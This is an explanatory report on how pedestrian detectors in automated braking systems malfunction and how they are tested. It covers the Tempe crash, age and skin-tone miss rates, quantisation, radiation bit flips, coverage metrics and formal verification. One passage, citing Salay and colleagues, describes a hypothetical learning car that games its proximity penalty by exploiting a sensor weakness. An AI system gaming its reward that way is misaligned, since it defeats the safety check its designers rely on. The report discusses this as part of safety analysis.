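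In the Tempe car, a working protection had been switched off for a different reason. Uber's software disabled the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking for pedestrians whenever the software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake controller had no way to prioritize between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though these results are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Uber later changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would take priority, so that both could run together. Whatever the reason for a bypass, a safety engineer needs to know what still protects people while it lasts. In Tempe, the remaining protection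 was a single operator, who was watching a video.

### Which pedestrians detectors miss

One of the main findings of the most extensive comparison by age and skin tone has changed since the first published version. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight published detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets: CityPersons, EuroCity-Day, EuroCity-Night and BDD100K. Two people labelled the age group and gender of each pedestrian who was at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, and a third settled disagreements. Only BDD100K already had skin-tone labels. The table gives the miss rates from the first version, rounded to whole percentages.

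| Detector | Adults | Children | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 27% | 53% | 8% | 39% |
| RetinaNet | 21% | 49% | 11% | 39% |
| Faster R-CNN | 7% | 28% | 7% | 4% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 8% | 31% | 6% | 4% |
| ALFNet | 37% | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| CSP | 38% | 50% | 61% | 65% |
| MGAN | 34% | 47% | 53% | 55% |
| PRNet | 45% | 61% | 60% | 59% |
| Average | 27% | 47% | 31% | 39% |

Every detector missed children more often than adults, by an average of 19.67 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Miss rates for women and men differed by 1.1 points overall, which was not significant, but by 3.5 points at night.

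The average skin-tone gap of 7.52 points came almost entirely from YOLOX and RetinaNet. The other six detectors had an average gap of about a quarter of a point, and some of them missed light-skinned people more often. In a 2024 revision, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li and colleagues report a skin-tone gap of 0.44 points, which is not significant. In dry weather, YOLOX and RetinaNet now miss slightly fewer dark-skinned than light-skinned people. The age gap remained, at 20.14 points.

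Anyone who cites this study for a large skin-tone bias is therefore relying on a result that the revised version replaced. Whether detectors have a skin-tone bias is still an open question, particularly for night driving. A year later, Khoshkdahan and colleagues listed skin tone among the known biases and cited a result of 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. The evidence for an age gap is much more consistent, because the gap appears in both versions of the study and with every detector.

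In the first version, the average miss rate rose from 22% by day to 42% at night for adults, and from 44% to 68% for children. However, EuroCity-Night contains only 68 labelled children, so one detector's measured miss rate of 69% for children has a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points.

Small samples can also make a bias seem to disappear. The average age gap was no smaller in rain (21.6 points) than in dry weather (21.3 points). The revised paper nevertheless suggests that rain may reduce bias, because the gap is no longer significant for three of the four detectors built specifically for pedestrians. All the miss rates for children in rain are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the sample contained about 20 children, too few for the test to confirm the bias.

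Children are harder to detect partly because they are small. Li and colleagues found that undetected pedestrians, like children, tend to occupy smaller rectangles in the image. A figure's height in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a child 1.10 metres tall at 31 metres looks as tall as a 1.75-metre adult at 50 metres. If a detector needs a figure to appear at least that tall, it detects the adult at 50 metres but the child only at 31. A car travelling at 72 km/h, the top speed in FMVSS 127, needs 29 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². If it braked as soon as it detected the pedestrian, it would stop 21 metres short of the adult but only two to three metres short of the child, and a delay of 0.2 seconds would be enough for it to hit the child.

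The study does not establish how much of the bias comes from size and how much from gaps in the training data. Li and colleagues repeated their analysis with as few as 20% of the adults and still found the bias, so the surplus of adults in the test images did not create it. The repeated analysis cannot show the effect of a surplus of adults in the training images, because the detectors had already finished training.

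### Posture, obstruction and the size of a gap

Besides age and skin tone, pedestrians can be grouped by posture and by which parts of the body are hidden, as Khoshkdahan and colleagues did using marked joint positions. Their detectors tended to do worse with people seen from the side, people whose legs were parallel and people with straight elbows. The side view matters most for braking, because somebody crossing the road in front of a car usually appears in profile.

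ALFNet's miss rate rose far more when a person's lower body was hidden than when the face was. With a threshold of 0.25 or 0.5, the rate was about 30 percentage points higher when a knee was hidden, but only four or five points higher when an eye was. This matters because parked cars hide the lower body. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the knee, though, since a person with a hidden knee often has hidden ankles and hips as well.

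These gaps depend on the detector's confidence threshold. For Cascade R-CNN, a hidden right knee raised the miss rate by 1.6 percentage points at a threshold of zero and by 12.6 points at 0.75. If engineers raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, most of the additional people missed may therefore be those who are already hard to detect. A fairness test has to use the same threshold as the finished car.

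A detector with a small gap between groups can still miss many people in the disadvantaged group. In the table of Li and colleagues' results, CSP misses half of the children and Faster R-CNN misses 28%, yet CSP looks fairer because its age gap is about 13 points and Faster R-CNN's is about 21. CSP also looks fairer by ratio, since it misses children 1.3 times as often as adults and Faster R-CNN misses them four times as often. Faster R-CNN would still be the better choice for children, if its false alarms were tolerable. Testers therefore need to set a maximum miss rate for each group as well as a limit on the gap between groups.

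These figures come from tests of published networks on separate still images, mostly without the tracking, radar and confirmation rules of a complete braking system, so they don't measure how often a production car fails to brake for a child. Those additions might shrink a detection gap, because a child missed in one frame may be found in the next. They might also widen it, as the rule requiring three detections in a row does for people the detector finds only intermittently.

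### How a 5% average can hide 14%

An overall miss rate does not show whether a detector misses some groups more often than others. Suppose a test set has 900 adults and 100 children, and the detector misses 36 adults (4%) and 14 children (14%). The overall miss rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. A buyer who sees only that figure cannot tell this detector from one that misses 5% of both groups.

The smaller a group is, the less its miss rate affects the average. Children made up about 3% of the people with age labels in Li and colleagues' datasets. At that share, a detector could miss 4% of adults and 37% of children and still miss only 5% of people overall.

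A separate miss rate for each group is reliable only if the test set includes enough people from that group. If a detector misses 14 of 100 children, its true miss rate for children could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. Collecting more ordinary street footage adds children slowly, because 97 of every 100 additional people would be adults. Testers who want a reliable figure for children have to look specifically for images of children, and images of children at night are even harder to find.

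### Why the impact labels overlap

In the invented test set, the detector is three and a half times as likely to miss a child as an adult. If the car relies on it for braking, the additional misses are missed hazards, and any of them can be lethal. The same malfunction can be lethal and also biased, because its errors are distributed unevenly among people.

A false alarm annoys the driver if the system only sounds a chime, but it can cause a rear-end collision if the system controls the brakes. Repeated false alarms can also cause missed hazards by leading an engineer to add a delay or a worker to bypass a camera.

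The Tempe crash involved a missed hazard, a delay meant to prevent false alarms, and a bias, because the software's weakness affected people crossing away from a crosswalk far more than other pedestrians. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have expected people to cross this way on city streets. The software's average performance over all pedestrians on the route could have looked good, because most of them would have been on pavements or at crossings, where its assumptions held.

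## Where malfunctions come from

The Uber software's weakness with people crossing the road outside a crosswalk came from its design. Other malfunctions come from the training images, the conversion of the network to run on its chip, or the chip itself. The repair depends on the cause, so retraining, for example, will not fix a memory fault.

### Requirements and training data

A requirement can be so vague that almost any dataset meets it. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on critical ML components, most of them in industry. One, a developer of perception functions, recalled a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. A team could meet it with 9,900 dry images and 100 rainy ones. If the network then misses people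 in the rain, it violates no written requirement, so verification does not reveal the problem. Six of the ten interviewees said that requirements for the variety of the data and criteria for its completeness were missing.

Gaps in the data can stay hidden throughout development. *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) cites models that distinguish benign from malignant moles. The models performed well in development but were inaccurate in practice for dark skin. A held-back validation set from the same collection would not expose such a gap, because it would lack the same cases.

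Wrong labels do the most damage when they follow a pattern. Suppose annotators mark only 40% of the people who stand half hidden behind parked cars. A network that learns these labels accurately gives such people a score of about 0.4, because 40% of similar shapes in the training data are labelled as pedestrians. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses nearly all of them, although the annotators missed only 60%. If the same annotators label the test images, most of these misses don't count as errors. If they had instead overlooked 5% of all people at random, typical scores would fall only to about 0.95, and nearly everyone would still pass the threshold.

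### Shortcuts, distribution shift and the training process

A network can also learn to recognise something that often appears with pedestrians instead of the pedestrians themselves. Balayn and colleagues list such spurious correlations among the known problems of image models. For example, a training set might contain 1,000 images with a pedestrian, 950 of them at a zebra crossing, and 1,000 images without one, 50 of which show an empty crossing. A network that responds only to the stripes classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 images correctly, or 95%. On the road, it misses everyone who crosses elsewhere and causes the vehicle to brake at empty crossings. Measuring the miss rate separately for people away from crossings would reveal that the network relies on the stripes.

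Distribution shift can raise the error rate of an unchanged network. Li and colleagues found average miss rates for adult pedestrians of 22% by day and 42% at night. At those rates, a detector misses 24% overall if nine in ten pedestrians appear in daylight, but 32% if half appear after dark, as they might on a commuter's winter route. Other shifts introduce objects absent from the training images, such as a new type of scooter. Heyn and colleagues call a model "stale" when its surroundings have changed so much that its performance falls below an acceptable level.

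*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) divides the error that remains after careful data collection into three parts. Approximation error arises when no setting of the network's parameters would give all the right answers, for example because designers chose a very small network to suit the chip. Generalisation error arises because the training set is only a sample of the inputs the network will receive. Optimisation error arises when training ends at a worse solution than the data allow.

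Training can also reach a different solution each time, even on the same images. Salay and colleagues warn that this makes networks hard to debug and earlier safety assessments hard to reuse. Retraining a network to recognise cyclists better may therefore also change how it recognises pedestrians.

### Quantisation and changed answers

Developers often train a network with 32-bit floating-point numbers and then convert it to a more compact format for the embedded chip. Quantisation replaces each number with the nearest multiple of a fixed step, so the chip can store it as a small whole number. With a step of 0.01, the whole numbers from −127 to 127 cover the range from −1.27 to 1.27 and fit into 8 bits. A weight (one of the numbers adjusted in training) of 0.234 becomes 23, which stands for 0.23.

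Suppose the last step of a detector multiplies two features of the image by these two weights, adds the products and reports a pedestrian if the sum exceeds 0.5. For simplicity, this example does not round the features.

| | Features | Original score | Quantised score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1.4 and 0.2 | 0.5028 | 0.4980 | Found before, missed now |
| Person B | 0.3 and 0.49 | 0.4994 | 0.5002 | Missed before, found now |

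Each version finds a different one of the two people, so their accuracy is identical even though both answers have changed. In a larger test, two versions that each miss 50 of 1,000 people could miss the same 50 or entirely different ones, in which case they disagree on 100 people. If the original missed distant adults and the quantised version misses children at the kerb, the quantised version is much more dangerous despite having the same accuracy. Testers can detect such changes by comparing the two versions' results image by image.

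*Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) compared fruit detectors before and after conversion to 16-bit numbers with TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for speeding up neural networks on its chips. Accuracy stayed close to that of the 32-bit originals, but accuracy is an average and does not show how many individual outputs changed.

Converting a network to run on a chip can change its mathematical functions as well as its numerical precision. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, prepared image classifiers for a Google accelerator that calculates only with 8-bit whole numbers. Its compiler did not support one of the functions in the networks, so the team substituted an approximation. They report no loss of accuracy. Because conversion can change a network in this way, tests of a braking system need to include the converted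 network, which is the version that runs in the car.

### Missed deadlines

A system can miss its deadline even when the network is fast enough, because preparing the image and processing the network's output also take time. In *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture*, the unconverted fruit detectors took about 29 milliseconds per image to run the network on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small embedded computer. That is less than the 33 milliseconds between images from a camera running at 30 frames a second. With image preparation and output processing included, throughput was only 26 to 27 images a second.

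If the software queues surplus frames, the delay grows. After ten seconds, 300 frames have arrived and about 265 have been processed. The remaining 35 delay detection by 1.3 seconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 18 metres. Dropping old frames stops the delay from growing, but leaves the tracking software with fewer frames.

Lower precision does not guarantee more speed. Without TensorRT, the 16-bit versions took slightly longer than the 32-bit ones, although they reduced power consumption from about 13 to 10.6 watts. With TensorRT, the 16-bit networks ran much faster.

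Speed also depends on how much power the chip may draw. *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2026) timed a network with 840 million parameters on a Jetson Orin NX. One pass took 134 milliseconds at 32 watts and 420 milliseconds at 10.8 watts. Both times exceed SMIRK's limit of 100 milliseconds. An engineer who tested at full power and later lowered the power limit to keep the housing cool could triple the delay without changing the network.

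### One flipped bit

Neutrons that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere can flip a bit in a chip. The effect depends mostly on which bit flips. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its magnitude as a power of two, and 23 fraction bits that set its digits. The table shows what a weight of 0.5 becomes when one bit flips.

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
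| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0.00000000000000000003 |
| Highest exponent bit | 170,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000 |

*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) gives the general rule that flipping exponent bit j, counting from zero, multiplies or divides the number by 2 to the power of 2ʲ. For the highest bit, j is 7 and the factor is 2¹²⁸. Flipping a fraction bit changes the number by at most half.

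In any number smaller than 2, the highest exponent bit is 0, so flipping it makes the number enormous. A weight changed this way dominates its sum, whatever the camera image. If the sum is positive, the huge value spreads through the following layers. If it is negative, a common type of layer sets it to zero, and a signal that should have indicated a pedestrian disappears. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight, as in the fifth row, and the effect is like removing one connection among millions.

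Experiments broadly support this explanation. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) flipped bits in a network that detects satellite anomalies. The exponent bits were the main weakness, and flips from 0 to 1 did somewhat more harm than flips from 1 to 0. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) found that a small number of flips in the lowest bits barely affected accuracy. *TreeFI* (2026) injected 65,536 single-bit faults at each of two bit positions in one layer of a small image network and found that the damage at the same position also varied strongly with the original stored value.

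Storing weights as whole numbers limits the damage a flipped bit can do. In the quantisation example, flipping the top bit of 23 in the usual signed 8-bit format gives −105, so the weight changes from 0.23 to −1.05. This may still change the network's answer, and *RAPID-DNN* (2026) notes that in such formats too, flips in sign and high-order bits generally do much more harm than flips in low-order bits. Quantisation therefore changes which faults matter, so *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) recommends reassessing a network's protection after compression.

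A bit flip in an intermediate result affects only one frame, so a rule that requires three detections in a row would normally filter out the resulting false alarm, but a flip in a stored weight can affect every frame until the software reloads the network.

### Error rates measured under neutron beams

Researchers place chips in a neutron beam to reproduce years of natural neutron exposure in hours. A silent error is a wrong output that comes without warning. Such an error is critical if it changes the network's final answer and tolerable if it only shifts the scores.

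Absolute rates are hard to find. Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, publish only relative rates for two NVIDIA graphics chips because absolute ones are commercially sensitive. *Assessment of Radiation-Induced Soft Error on Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (2024) gives absolute rates for an object detector on uncrewed boats. The rate was 34.3 silent errors per billion hours at sea level, or one every 29 million hours, and 308.6 per billion hours at Lake Titicaca, high in the Andes. The study's 77 failures included missed objects and detections of objects that did not exist.

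Most silent errors in classifiers are tolerable because they don't change the predicted class. On the older of the two graphics chips, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues measured 50.88 tolerable errors for every 3.53 critical ones, so about 6% of the silent errors changed the class. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) had earlier found about 4% on a small embedded chip. These percentages may not hold for a pedestrian detector, because a shift in a bounding box can matter even if the label stays the same.

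The effect of an error also depends on where in the network it occurs. Coelho and colleagues exposed Coral accelerators to the beam for 266 hours, equivalent to about 29 million years at the natural neutron level in New York. In the two standard networks they examined in detail, 15% and 20% of the silent errors in the first processing step, which turns the image into a compact code, changed the final class. Errors in the later layers were more frequent but rarely changed the class. The larger network had 5.3 times the silent error rate of the smaller one, but it was 97% accurate, compared with 93% for the smaller one. If absolute rates on the Coral resemble those of the boat detector, the four-point gain in accuracy matters far more than the additional radiation errors.

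Simulated faults can exaggerate both the problem and the benefit of a remedy. When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected faults into the calculations of an image classifier, 46.35% of the faults changed the output and 10.65% changed the class. So 23% of the changed outputs were critical, compared with 6% in the beam. They then capped intermediate values at six, trained the network with simulated faults and filtered out invalid numbers. These measures reduced the share of injected faults that changed the class from 10.65% to 0.10%, about a hundredfold. In the beam, they reduced critical errors on the same chip by a factor of only 3.5.

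Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let a chip repair a single flipped bit. *Trikarenos* (2024) describes a general-purpose embedded chip whose memory corrected all 18,786 errors that occurred under the beam. On the newer graphics chip that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested, error correction reduced the unprotected network's tolerable errors by 58% but tripled the rate of crashes. The crashes increased largely because the chip raises an alarm when it detects two flips it can't repair. A crash is easier to notice than a silent error, but the braking function is unavailable until the chip restarts. The Coral accelerator's input buffers have no error protection.

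### Wrong assumptions between components

Two components can each pass their own tests and still fail together. Balayn and colleagues mention software that converts images into the wrong format before they reach the network. Suppose the camera software stores the colours of each pixel in the order red, green, blue, but the network is built to read them as blue, green, red. The network then reads a red coat with the values 200, 30, 30 as blue. No program crashes, and the network still detects many people by their shape, so the mistake may appear only as slightly lower accuracy.

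Malfunctions are hard to trace when a supplier keeps a component's internals secret. An engineer who tests automated driving functions told Heyn and colleagues that his team could see only inputs and outputs. After a malfunction, they could not tell whether classification, planning or execution was at fault.

### How practitioners find causes

Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) interviewed 42 practitioners for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems*, kept 37 of the interviews and identified 18 recurring problems. They traced most of these to a lack of suitable tools, the organisation of the work or developers' limited knowledge. The interviewees worked on many kinds of software, not only safety-critical machines. In a follow-up survey, 21 practitioners rated how often they encountered each problem, but these ratings do not show what share of failures each cause produces.

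Balayn and colleagues asked 18 practitioners to decide whether a hypothetical image model was ready for use. They overlooked some types of faults and generally did not use the debugging methods that researchers have proposed. This is a reason to distrust any count of causes based on developers' own reports, since it would omit shortcuts the model had learned that developers did not look for.

Later experiments, including the neutron-beam tests and the timing measurements from 2025 and 2026, give firmer numbers for some of the causes. These numbers can make bit flips and missed deadlines look more important than vague requirements or poor labels, just because they are easier to measure in a laboratory.

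### Random faults and systematic insufficiencies

A failure rate per hour is a sensible measure for bit flips, because they strike identical chips independently and at unpredictable times. A gap in the training data, by contrast, causes a systematic fault. If the network misses a person in a dark coat at a certain angle, every car with the same software misses that person in the same image, and repeating the test gives the same result. The failure rate depends on how often a car encounters that situation, so it differs between a taxi that works at night and a car driven only by day.

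The two kinds of error also differ greatly in frequency. Suppose a million cars each drive 400 hours a year. At 34.3 silent errors per billion hours, radiation would corrupt about 14 outputs a year across the fleet. A detector that processes 10 frames a second and errs on one in ten thousand would produce about 1.4 billion wrong outputs in the same year. Most errors of either kind would be harmless, and a flipped weight can spoil many frames in a row, so these figures do not predict the number of accidents. But with a ratio of about a hundred million to one, a manufacturer who wants fewer missed pedestrians should probably spend more effort on data than on protection against radiation.

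ISO 26262 reflects this division only in part. An engineer interviewed by Heyn and colleagues pointed out that the standard gives guidance on acceptable fault rates for hardware but not for software, for which it prescribes a development process. That approach suits a conventional program, which engineers can correct line by line until they know of no remaining defect. It is less suited to a neural network, because developers expect some wrong answers even when they have followed every step. ISO 21448 addresses such insufficiencies but does not express them as a constant rate per hour.

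### Does machine learning have failure modes of its own?

Salay and colleagues argued in 2017 that machine learning brings new faults but no new failure modes. A faulty training set or an unsuitable network structure has no exact counterpart in conventional software, but it can only increase the rate of incorrect outputs. Conventional software mostly fails in the same way, so the researchers concluded that the existing recommendations for failure analysis in ISO 26262 also apply to ML components.

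The same paper also describes "unique ways an ML component can fail". Its example is a car that learns by trial and error and is penalized for driving too close to others. The car might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is. Salay and colleagues regard this as a new type of hazard but trace it to a fault in the penalty rule, so it still fits the standard's scheme.

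A conventional failure analysis traces a fault from one small part to the next until it reaches the output. But four of the ten practitioners interviewed in Heyn and colleagues' study said they could see their ML model only as a black box, which leaves them without a failure model. They know that the result will be "a wrong output", but not which inputs will trigger it or how the errors will cluster.

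An analysis that considers one output at a time would not detect bias. Each failure to detect a child, for example, is an ordinary wrong output, and the higher miss rate for children shows up only across many images.

Salay and colleagues are right that an empty list of pedestrians leaves the brakes off, whether the cause is a missing image, a flipped bit or a programming error. Their conclusion that existing failure analysis carries over is less convincing, because engineers also have to establish how a fault leads to the failure. They can estimate a rate for bit flips and trace the corrupted number through the network, but when the fault is a gap in the data, they usually have to run tests to find the inputs that produce the wrong answer.

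## Testing the model on its own

Before a network controls anything, engineers can feed it stored or altered images and check its output. These tests are cheap and repeatable, and a failure hurts nobody. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) distinguishes test-based verification, which measures errors on data kept apart from training, from formal verification, which proves that the model has a stated property. If either gives a bad result, developers collect more data or retrain the model.

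### How test images leak into training

A test on held-back images measures generalisation only if the network has not trained on nearly identical images. This is easy to get wrong with video. Suppose a camera films 100 people crossing a road, taking 50 frames of each person at 10 frames per second, and a developer puts a random fifth of the 5,000 frames into the test set. The frames just before and after a test frame are both in the test set only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The other 96% of test frames have a near-copy in the training set, showing the same person a tenth of a second earlier or later.

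Suppose a network detects people it trained on in 99% of frames and strangers in 90%. If the training and test sets share frames from the same recordings, the test gives a miss rate of about 1%, although the rate on the road, where the car meets strangers, is 10%. The remedy is to assign each recording entirely to either the training set or the test set. It is preferable to separate whole streets and days in the same way, because a network can also memorise a wall or a row of parked cars. SMIRK's final test set similarly used pedestrian figures that did not appear in its training set.

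Developers can also leak information by consulting the same test set too often. Suppose a team trains 20 networks that each miss 5% of people, tests them all on the same 1,000 images and keeps the best. The measured miss rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the networks err independently, the best one will appear to miss about 3.7% of people, but it would still miss about 5% on a fresh test set. For this reason, Ashmore and colleagues want the team to produce verification data independently of the training data.

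### Results by subgroup and condition

Independent data can still be too similar to the training data to reveal a weakness. A group at the West University of Timisoara trained compact traffic-sign networks on German signs and also tested them on Belgian and Chinese ones, keeping only the sign types that the countries share. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that one network classified 96.45% of the German signs correctly, 88.17% of the Belgian and 81.50% of the Chinese. Testing only on German signs would not have revealed that its error rate was more than three times as high on the Belgian signs and more than five times as high on the Chinese.

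A useful test report breaks the miss rate down by the conditions of the operational design domain as well as by groups of people. Ashmore and colleagues allow testers to choose some of the verification data deliberately, which is the only practical way to get enough examples of rare combinations. Suppose 3% of the people in street footage are children, and 10% of people appear at night, 10% in rain and 10% half hidden. If these conditions are independent, three people in 100,000 are half-hidden children on a rainy night. A team that relied on ordinary footage would have to label about 3.3 million people to get 100 such examples.

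A test set stocked in this way no longer has the same mix of conditions as the road, so its average miss rate doesn't estimate the rate on the road until testers reweight it. A detector that misses 4% of people by day and 12% at night misses 8% overall on a test set with equal numbers of daytime and nighttime pedestrians. For a car that meets a tenth of its pedestrians at night, the expected miss rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 12% = 4.8%.

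### Metamorphic testing

All these tests need a correct label for every image. Metamorphic testing works without labels because it compares the network's outputs for two related images. The tester changes an image in a way that should not alter the output, such as adding rain, and runs the network on both versions. If the outputs differ, at least one is wrong. The expected relationship between the two outputs is called a metamorphic relation, and it can be something other than equality. When the tester mirrors an image, for instance, the rectangle around a pedestrian should move to the mirrored position.

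Take 1,000 images with one person in each, and add artificial rain to all of them:

| | Found in rain | Missed in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the original | 880 | 70 |
| Missed in the original | 20 | 30 |

The network contradicts itself in the 70 pairs and the 20 pairs, so the tester knows that at least 90 of the 2,000 answers are wrong without labelling any images. This eases the oracle problem considerably, since a person needs to look at only 90 pairs of images instead of labelling everything. The true number of wrong answers is 150, because the network also missed 30 people in both images, which adds 60 wrong answers. The test doesn't detect these because a consistent mistake produces no contradiction, so even a detector that never finds anybody would pass.

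The method also assumes that the change does not alter the correct answer. Heavy artificial rain may hide a distant person so completely that no human could find them either. The network is not at fault if its results with and without the rain then differ, but the person is still in the road, so the team has to record the case as a limit of the camera. Mirroring is harmless for pedestrians, but it turns a "keep left" sign into "keep right". Artificial rain may also be too unlike real rain, which leaves drops on the lens and reflections on the asphalt, so a network that ignores artificial streaks may still fail in a downpour.

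A relation that holds for the detector's output may not hold for the car's behaviour. Rain should not change whether the detector reports a person, but it should make the car brake earlier. At 50 km/h a car needs 13.8 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², and 24 metres if a wet road allows only 4 m/s². A test that required the same braking point in both conditions could therefore make the car brake too late to avoid a collision on the wet road.

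Testers can also run several networks on the same images and examine those where the outputs disagree. *DeepXplore* (2017) used this method, called differential testing, to search for inputs that cause errors. This method can miss errors too, because networks trained on similar data may all fail to detect the same person.

### Neuron coverage

Testers can't determine from any of these methods when to stop. For ordinary programs, engineers use code coverage, the share of lines that at least one test has executed, because a line that never ran may contain any mistake. Some industries require stricter versions. Tambon and colleagues note that the requirements of the aviation software standard DO-178C include MC/DC, a criterion that calls for tests of all the conditions that contribute to a decision.

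Line coverage is useless for a network, since the same few lines of code process every image. *DeepXplore* therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. Here is a toy network with four neurons and a threshold of 0.25:

| Test image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult by day | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 50% |
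| Empty road | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 75% |
| Adult at night | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 100% |

Real networks are harder to cover. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits together activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

The toy example also shows where the analogy is weak, because three images reach full coverage and none of them contains a child. A line of code usually does one identifiable job, so running it can at least expose a mistake in it. A neuron contributes to the answer for many kinds of image, and its effect depends on its exact value and the values of all the other neurons. Later criteria are finer. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one that divides the range of values each neuron took in training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. With 10,000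 neurons and 100 sections each, there are a million targets, but none specifically requires an image of a child.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Several teams have tested whether coverage indicates how well a test set finds faults. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) used 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. The equal size matters because larger test sets tend to have both higher coverage and more failures, which would create a correlation by itself. Each set contained a different share of adversarial images, which have small, calculated changes that make the network answer wrongly. If coverage indicated fault-finding power, sets with more of these images should have had higher coverage. For a criterion modelled on MC/DC, the rank correlation was −0.54, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Five other criteria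 also showed no useful positive correlation.

Adversarial images are an unusual kind of fault, so this experiment alone is not conclusive. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of subsets of test data with the faults they detect and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reviews further experiments. One used natural images and found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of images the network got wrong. In another, retraining that raised coverage did not reliably make networks more robust. In a third, a search that also tried to raise coverage found fewer test inputs than a search without that goal.

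*DeepXplore* defends coverage on the grounds that it reflects how varied the test inputs are, and that a varied test set is useful even if coverage does not count faults. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) takes a similar position and suggests that developers use the metrics to understand and debug a network.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that coverage-driven searches are less effective than gradient-based ones, which calculate the most harmful change to an image. But retraining on the gradient-based failures did not repair the faults that the coverage-driven searches had found. The two methods seem to find different faults, so using only gradient-based searches could miss some.

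This supports using coverage-driven search as one more source of test images, but not a release criterion such as "95% neuron coverage", which a team could meet without testing the situations that lead to deaths. Researchers are still proposing better criteria, which others dispute. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews one that treats each layer separately and accounts for how neuron values are distributed.

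### Robustness tests and a proof by hand

Gradient-based search is the usual robustness test. The tester sets a limit, for example that each colour value in an image may change by at most 2 of its 255 steps. Software calculates whether raising or lowering each value would reduce the network's pedestrian score, shifts the values slightly in that direction, brings any that exceed the limit back within it, and repeats. If the network then misses the person, the tester has a counterexample, but a failed search does not rule out a harmful change within the limit.

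Formal verification can rule it out. Take a network with a single input x, the change in an image's brightness on an arbitrary scale, and two neurons that replace negative results with zero:

- A = max(0, x + 1)
- B = max(0, x)
- pedestrian score = 0.6 + 0.2A − 0.25B

The network reports a pedestrian when the score exceeds 0.5. The tester wants to prove that it reports one for every brightness change from −1 to 1, which covers infinitely many images. The table gives the range of values each neuron can take and the resulting range of scores.

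| x | A | B | Bounds on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.55 to 1.00 |

The first row combines the smallest A with the largest B and gives a lower bound of 0.35, which is too low to prove that the score stays above 0.5. No single x produces that combination, because A is 0 only at x = −1 and B is 1 only at x = 1. Splitting the interval in two removes most of the gap between the lower bound and the real minimum of 0.6. The bound is then above 0.5 in both halves, so the property holds.

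The proof applies only for x between −1 and 1. At x = 8, A is 9, B is 8 and the score is 0.6 + 1.8 − 2.0 = 0.4, so the network misses the pedestrian.

Larger networks need many more splits. Each neuron of this type is either active or at zero, so 300 of them allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification tools avoid checking most of these individually by calculating tight bounds for whole groups of cases and splitting only where the bounds are inconclusive, a method called branch and bound.

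### Aircraft networks and the latest competition

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons in six layers, five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. Researchers wrote ten properties to check, four on all 45 networks and six on one network each, which gives 186 problems. Some of the first attempts to solve them never finished, and the rest took from seconds to days.

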